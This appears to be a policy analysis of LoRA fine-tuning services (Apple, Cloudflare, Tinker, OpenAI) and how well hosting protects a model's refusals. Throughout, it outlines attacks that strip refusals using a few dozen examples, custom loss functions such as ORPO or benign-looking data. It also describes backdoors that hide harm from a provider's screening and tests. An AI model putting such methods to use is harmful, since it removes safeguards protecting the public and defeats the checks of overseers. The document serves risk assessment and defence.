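With version 26 of its operating systems, Apple let app developers add LoRA adapters to the language model built into its phones, tablets, computers and headsets. Apple's training toolkit page, *Foundation Models adapter training*, describes the procedure. Developers collected 100 to 1,000 pairs of prompts and answers for a simple task, or more than 5,000 for a complex one. They trained the adapter on a Mac with at least 32 GB of memory or a Linux machine with GPUs, then exported it in Apple's format. Apple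 said it chose LoRA because it lowered the training cost and let many apps share one base model.

Each adapter took about 160 MB, which is small for a model but doesn't tightly limit what someone can teach the model. If each parameter takes two bytes, 160 MB holds about 80 million parameters, nearly twice as many as a rank-16 adapter for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. If each parameter can store two bits of information, the adapter could hold about 800 times as much as 390 harmful examples require.

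Apple left developers to train adapters on their own computers. LoRA training needs the base model, so the toolkit included model assets along with sample training code. Developers chose the data, the number of passes through it and the learning rate, and could also have replaced the loss function. They could modify any of the sample code except the export code, because the finished adapter had to match the system model exactly.

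Giving developers the model assets also made the device's restrictions less effective, because a developer might have been able to alter the copy on their own computer in ways other than training an adapter. Developers had to accept terms and conditions before downloading the toolkit, though.

Apple's main protections lay outside the adapter. Developers had to belong to its developer programme, so Apple could hold the account holder responsible. The account holder also had to request an entitlement from Apple to deploy an adapter in an app. Developers did not need the entitlement to train an adapter or test it locally. The entitlement could therefore protect the public from a harmful app, but it could not stop a developer who privately wanted a model that complied with harmful requests. An operating system can also filter prompts and answers separately from the model, and training an adapter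 does not change that filter.

Apple asked developers to check each adapter for safety, and its data format included fields meant to improve safety. Both measures depend on the developer's good faith, so they would help careless developers more than they would hinder malicious ones.

Each toolkit version worked only with a particular version of the system model, so developers had to retrain their adapters whenever Apple changed it. The last toolkit version was 26.0.0. When a developer asked about an edition for OS 27 in *Adapter Training Toolkit*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, the reply was "we're no longer supporting adapters as of OS 27". Neither the reply nor the toolkit page gives a reason. Apple had already warned that adapters had steep training requirements and advised developers to try better prompts first, so the burden of retraining may have played a part, though this is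 a guess. The withdrawal is not evidence that adapters had proved unsafe.

### Adapters trained elsewhere

Cloudflare, which runs websites and software for other businesses, accepts finished adapters on its own servers. As of February 2026, according to Cloudflare's *Using LoRA adapters*, an adapter could have a rank of up to 32 and a file size below 300 MB, and each account could test up to 100 adapters.

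Cloudflare's limits apply to the adapter's shape. The customer trains the adapter elsewhere, with any data and any loss function, so Cloudflare has no training file to screen. That leaves the rank cap, which does not protect the model's refusals. Cloudflare can still stop serving an adapter, because the model runs on its machines.

Accepting finished adapters also creates a risk for careless customers. Cloudflare points customers to a collection of adapters that other people have published. A customer who picks one may know nothing about the examples it was trained on, and carefully reading their own data won't help.

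### Tinker

Thinking Machines launched Tinker in October 2025. Unlike Cloudflare, Tinker runs the training as well as the finished model. The customer writes a short program on an ordinary computer, which sends examples and a loss function to Tinker, requests adapter updates, and can sample answers from the model at any point in the run. *Tinker*, the introduction to the service's documentation, states that it trains LoRA adapters and does not offer full fine-tuning.

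The restriction appears to have lasted. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Primer* repeated it in July 2026. In October, the company's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) described work to speed up the LoRA-specific parts of the software.

The company justifies the restriction by performance rather than safety, citing its results in *LoRA Without Regret*. *Fine-Tuning Simplified*, an article about Tinker's launch, adds that LoRA spreads the cost of training one base model over many fine-tuning runs.

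Tinker's adapters have a default rank of 32, but customers can choose a higher one, and Thinking Machines advises those with large datasets to do so. Its rough rule is that an adapter should have at least as many parameters as the training answers have tokens. A rank-32 adapter for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model has about 88 million parameters. By this rule, that is enough for about 175,000 answers of 500 tokens each, whereas Dombrowski and colleagues needed only 51 examples to make most Llama models comply with harmful requests.

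Tinker's customers also write their own loss function, which probably matters more for safety than the rank does. They could choose ORPO, which removed most of Gemma 2's refusals where plain imitation through LoRA had hardly worked. They can also question the model during training to see whether a change is working. An adaptive attacker on Tinker has nearly as much freedom as one with a private machine, except that the host can see the data and close the account.

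For most of the models on Tinker, closing a customer's account would do little to prevent harmful fine-tuning. The service launched with 14 models from the Qwen and Llama families and has added more than 20 since, mostly open-weight models from other developers. Customers can download their trained weights and use them elsewhere. A customer whom Thinking Machines expelled could also continue fine-tuning the public weights on other hardware.

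Hardware is an obstacle to tuning the largest models, though. Thinking Machines' *Inkling* (2026) introduced an open-weight model with 975 billion parameters, which take up about 490 GB when stored at 4 bits each, compared with 35 GB for the Llama model that Lermen and colleagues tuned on one rented GPU. A service that supplies the machines makes such a model much easier to tune, for attackers as well as customers. Screening for misuse would offset some of the added risk.

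### Hosted fine-tuning as a stage before open weights

In its 2026 essay on open weights, Thinking Machines argues for hosted access to models whose weights are not yet public. It proposes that developers widen access in steps, first letting a small group prompt the model, then opening it to the public under monitoring, and possibly releasing the weights later. Hosted fine-tuning adds a stage before the weights are released, in which customers bring their own data, loss functions and training loops while the provider keeps the weights.

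The company concedes that this stage allows worse misuse than prompting alone, but argues that it is still less risky than releasing the weights because the provider can monitor usage, maintain guardrails and revoke access. Although Tinker trains only adapters, the essay does not list LoRA among these protections or mention adapters or rank.

Trusted defenders would get early access to a model to find weaknesses and patch their systems. Vetted defenders could also fine-tune it, and vetted safety researchers could examine its internals. As evidence that defenders need fine-tuning, the essay cites the winners of the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, who tuned a model to find and fix software flaws. It also cites gpt-oss-safeguard, the safety classifiers that OpenAI made from its open models. But OpenAI had already published those models' weights,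 so the example supports fine-tuning in general more than it supports keeping a model hosted.

Under the proposal, the developer chooses the most open option that the evidence supports, so a model does not move to the next stage automatically. A model that the developer holds back today may become less risky as defences improve. The essay does not specify what evidence should justify or halt the next step. Thinking Machines says it will publish a fuller framework, including conditions for stopping. Until then, outsiders have no fixed standard for judging a release.

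Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (November 2026) announced a 594-billion-parameter model that customers could at first use and tune only on Tinker. The company kept the weights closed but intended to publish them a week later, after outside safety testing had finished. Customers could tune the model immediately but could not download their checkpoints until then.

A week is little time to learn from customers' misuse, and the announcement makes the release depend on the outside testers' work, not on what monitoring finds. Still, the plan separates the effects of hosting and rank unusually well, because Tinker trains LoRA adapters on a model whether or not its weights are public. When the weights come out, the company loses its power to watch and stop the people who tune the model, while the adapters stay the same.

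### The test of Inkling without refusals

For the earlier Inkling release, the company decided that the model was ready for the last stage partly because, in its test, Inkling variants trained to comply with harmful requests did about as well as existing open models on weapons and cyber tasks.

Four outside organizations tested Inkling before its release. FAR.AI, a non-profit safety research group, checked whether it would help with weapons and cyberattacks, and Scale AI tested for general misuse. Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage. According to Thinking Machines, none found capabilities that would meaningfully raise the risk above that of existing open models.

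These results support Thinking Machines' judgment that releasing Inkling would add little risk because attackers could already download models that were as capable or more so. That judgment is relative to the models already available, so the same test could give a very different answer for a model more capable than every open one. The company expects its approach to change as its models get closer to the frontier.

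The company's account gives no scores, so readers can't see how close the variants came to the level that would have worried the company. It describes training for compliance, not the kind of specialist training that Wallace and colleagues used to raise gpt-oss's skill in biology, so the test is weak evidence of what an attacker with good data and a large budget could teach Inkling. The account also doesn't specify whether the team used LoRA or full fine-tuning, but this matters less for a decision about open weights, since anyone who downloads the model can choose either.

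### OpenAI closes its fine-tuning service

OpenAI is ending self-serve fine-tuning, the business that Thinking Machines is building. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company closed the service on 7 May 2026 to organizations that had never used it. On 2 July it stopped accepting training jobs from organizations that had not run a tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new training jobs until 6 January 2027.

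Customers can keep using a tuned model until OpenAI retires its base model. OpenAI plans to retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions on 14 January 2027, and a model tuned from one of these on the last possible day will be available for about a week.

Sawers (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*, quotes the email in which OpenAI explained the decision to developers. OpenAI said that its newer models follow instructions and formats much better than earlier ones did, and that "Prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster". In 2022, Liu and colleagues had argued the opposite. One customer, in the forum thread *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, wondered whether OpenAI's motive was to save money, and another, in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, suspected a shortage of GPUs.

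Safety is not part of the reason Sawers quotes for the closure, but the closure will remove one way to attack OpenAI's models. A host can also withdraw models that customers have already tuned. OpenAI scheduled the tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model that Qi and colleagues attacked in 2023, for removal on 23 October 2026. Such a removal covers every customer's copy, including any whose harmful training nobody noticed.

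A host also decides which models customers may tune. One customer in the second thread said that, by the time of the announcement, supervised fine-tuning covered only the GPT-4.1 family and reinforcement fine-tuning only o4-mini. If that is right, OpenAI was already keeping its newest models out of the service. Limiting fine-tuning to older models restricts what a successful attack can gain.

Other providers have not followed OpenAI. Sawers reported in May 2026 that businesses could still tune Google's Gemini models through Vertex AI and Anthropic's Claude models through Amazon Bedrock, and that anyone willing to work with open models could still use LoRA and QLoRA. Customers who leave OpenAI to tune open models on their own machines will lose whatever screening it did, so the closure could leave some careless customers less protected.

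### Attacks on commercial services

Outside researchers have shown that hosted services can fail to preserve a model's refusals after fine-tuning. Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) reported in *Jailbreak-Tuning*, published through FAR.AI, that fine-tuned models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic fully complied with requests for help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and other crimes. They add that earlier attacks are blocked by current moderation systems, removed only some of the safeguards, or made the answers worse. Newer models also seemed more vulnerable than older ones. They conclude that anyone who releases a fine-tunable model should assume they have also released its "evil twin", with the same abilities and no safeguards.

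The result counts against the services' defences as a whole but is much less informative about low rank. As in the GPT-3.5 Turbo attack, the providers decided which weights the training changed, so we can't tell from it whether an adapter was enough or whether full fine-tuning would have done more harm. The findings date from July 2025, and the companies may have strengthened their defences since.

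### What hosting adds, and what low rank adds

The services differ in who controls the training and who has the model.

| Arrangement | Who runs the training | Who chooses the loss function | Who has the base weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, OS 26 | Developer | Developer | Apple, and developers through the toolkit |
| Cloudflare | Customer | Customer | Cloudflare, and whoever trained the adapter |
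| Tinker, open models | Thinking Machines | Customer | Anyone |
| Tinker, Inkling 2 Small at launch | Thinking Machines | Customer | Thinking Machines |
| OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI |

In the first three rows, someone outside the company can run the same model without the company's supervision. A provider can hope to stop a customer completely only in the last two rows, where it can screen the training data, test the tuned model, monitor its use and revoke access.

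Screening has the best-documented weakness. Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), written by researchers who had attacked GPT-3.5 Turbo, reports that they did not need openly harmful data. Between 10 and 100 examples that moderation tools did not flag also produced a model that complied with a wide range of harmful requests. OpenAI seems to have tightened its checks since then, and customers have complained that it rejected files that its public moderation tool had passed. Stricter screening will stop more attacks but also turn away more honest customers.

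A provider can also test the tuned model with prompts before handing it over. This should work well for catching accidental harm, because a careless customer has no reason to hide it. A deliberate attacker might hide the harm with a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave only when a secret signal appears in the prompt. Murphy and colleagues found that backdoors made their attacks stealthier and more severe.

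After a customer fine-tunes a model, the provider can still monitor its use by running a separate classifier on every prompt and answer. The customer's fine-tuning does not change that classifier. The provider loses this ability if customers can download both the base model and their adapters.

Revoking access limits how long misuse can last, so how much it helps depends on what the attacker wants. Someone who needs a single set of instructions may get them before anyone notices. A criminal group that wants the model's help with months of intrusions has to keep using it while the provider is watching, which gives the provider many more chances to catch the group.

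None of these protections requires low rank. If OpenAI ran full fine-tuning on its own machines, it could still screen files, test the resulting model, monitor its use and switch it off. A developer who published the weights and recommended LoRA could do none of this. Adapters make the host's work somewhat easier, but only in storage and convenience. They are small enough that a provider could keep every customer's adapter for later inspection, whereas a full copy of Inkling would take up nearly two terabytes at 16 bits per number. The provider can also return to the original model by unloading the adapter.

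Stanford HAI argues that closed models are much closer in risk to open ones when customers can fine-tune them, because removing refusals through OpenAI's service was as easy and cheap as removing them from Llama 2. It recommends that policymakers focus less on whether a model is open or closed and more on how people use it afterwards, sharing information, and reducing harm.

The Stanford brief and Thinking Machines' essay conflict less than they seem to. The brief presents evidence on how easily someone can remove refusals, and Thinking Machines largely agrees on that point. The company sees the advantage of hosting in what a provider can do afterward, such as monitoring use and revoking access. The brief does not test these measures, and the essay gives no figures on how often they stop misuse. Stanford HAI's comparison with open weights is about right if a provider rarely checks how customers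 use their tuned models, but close monitoring and quick action could prevent much of the harm that requires sustained use.

Close monitoring can make a service harder to sell, though. Thinking Machines reports strong interest in custom models from industries with demanding security requirements, and it offers them encryption, private network connections and a promise never to train on their content. That promise still allows it to check the content for misuse, but a bank or a drug company may not want its provider to read what its model produces. Tinker gives the customer's own administrators audit logs and control over who can train. These tools would help a company catch an employee who misused its account, but not if the company itself were the attacker.
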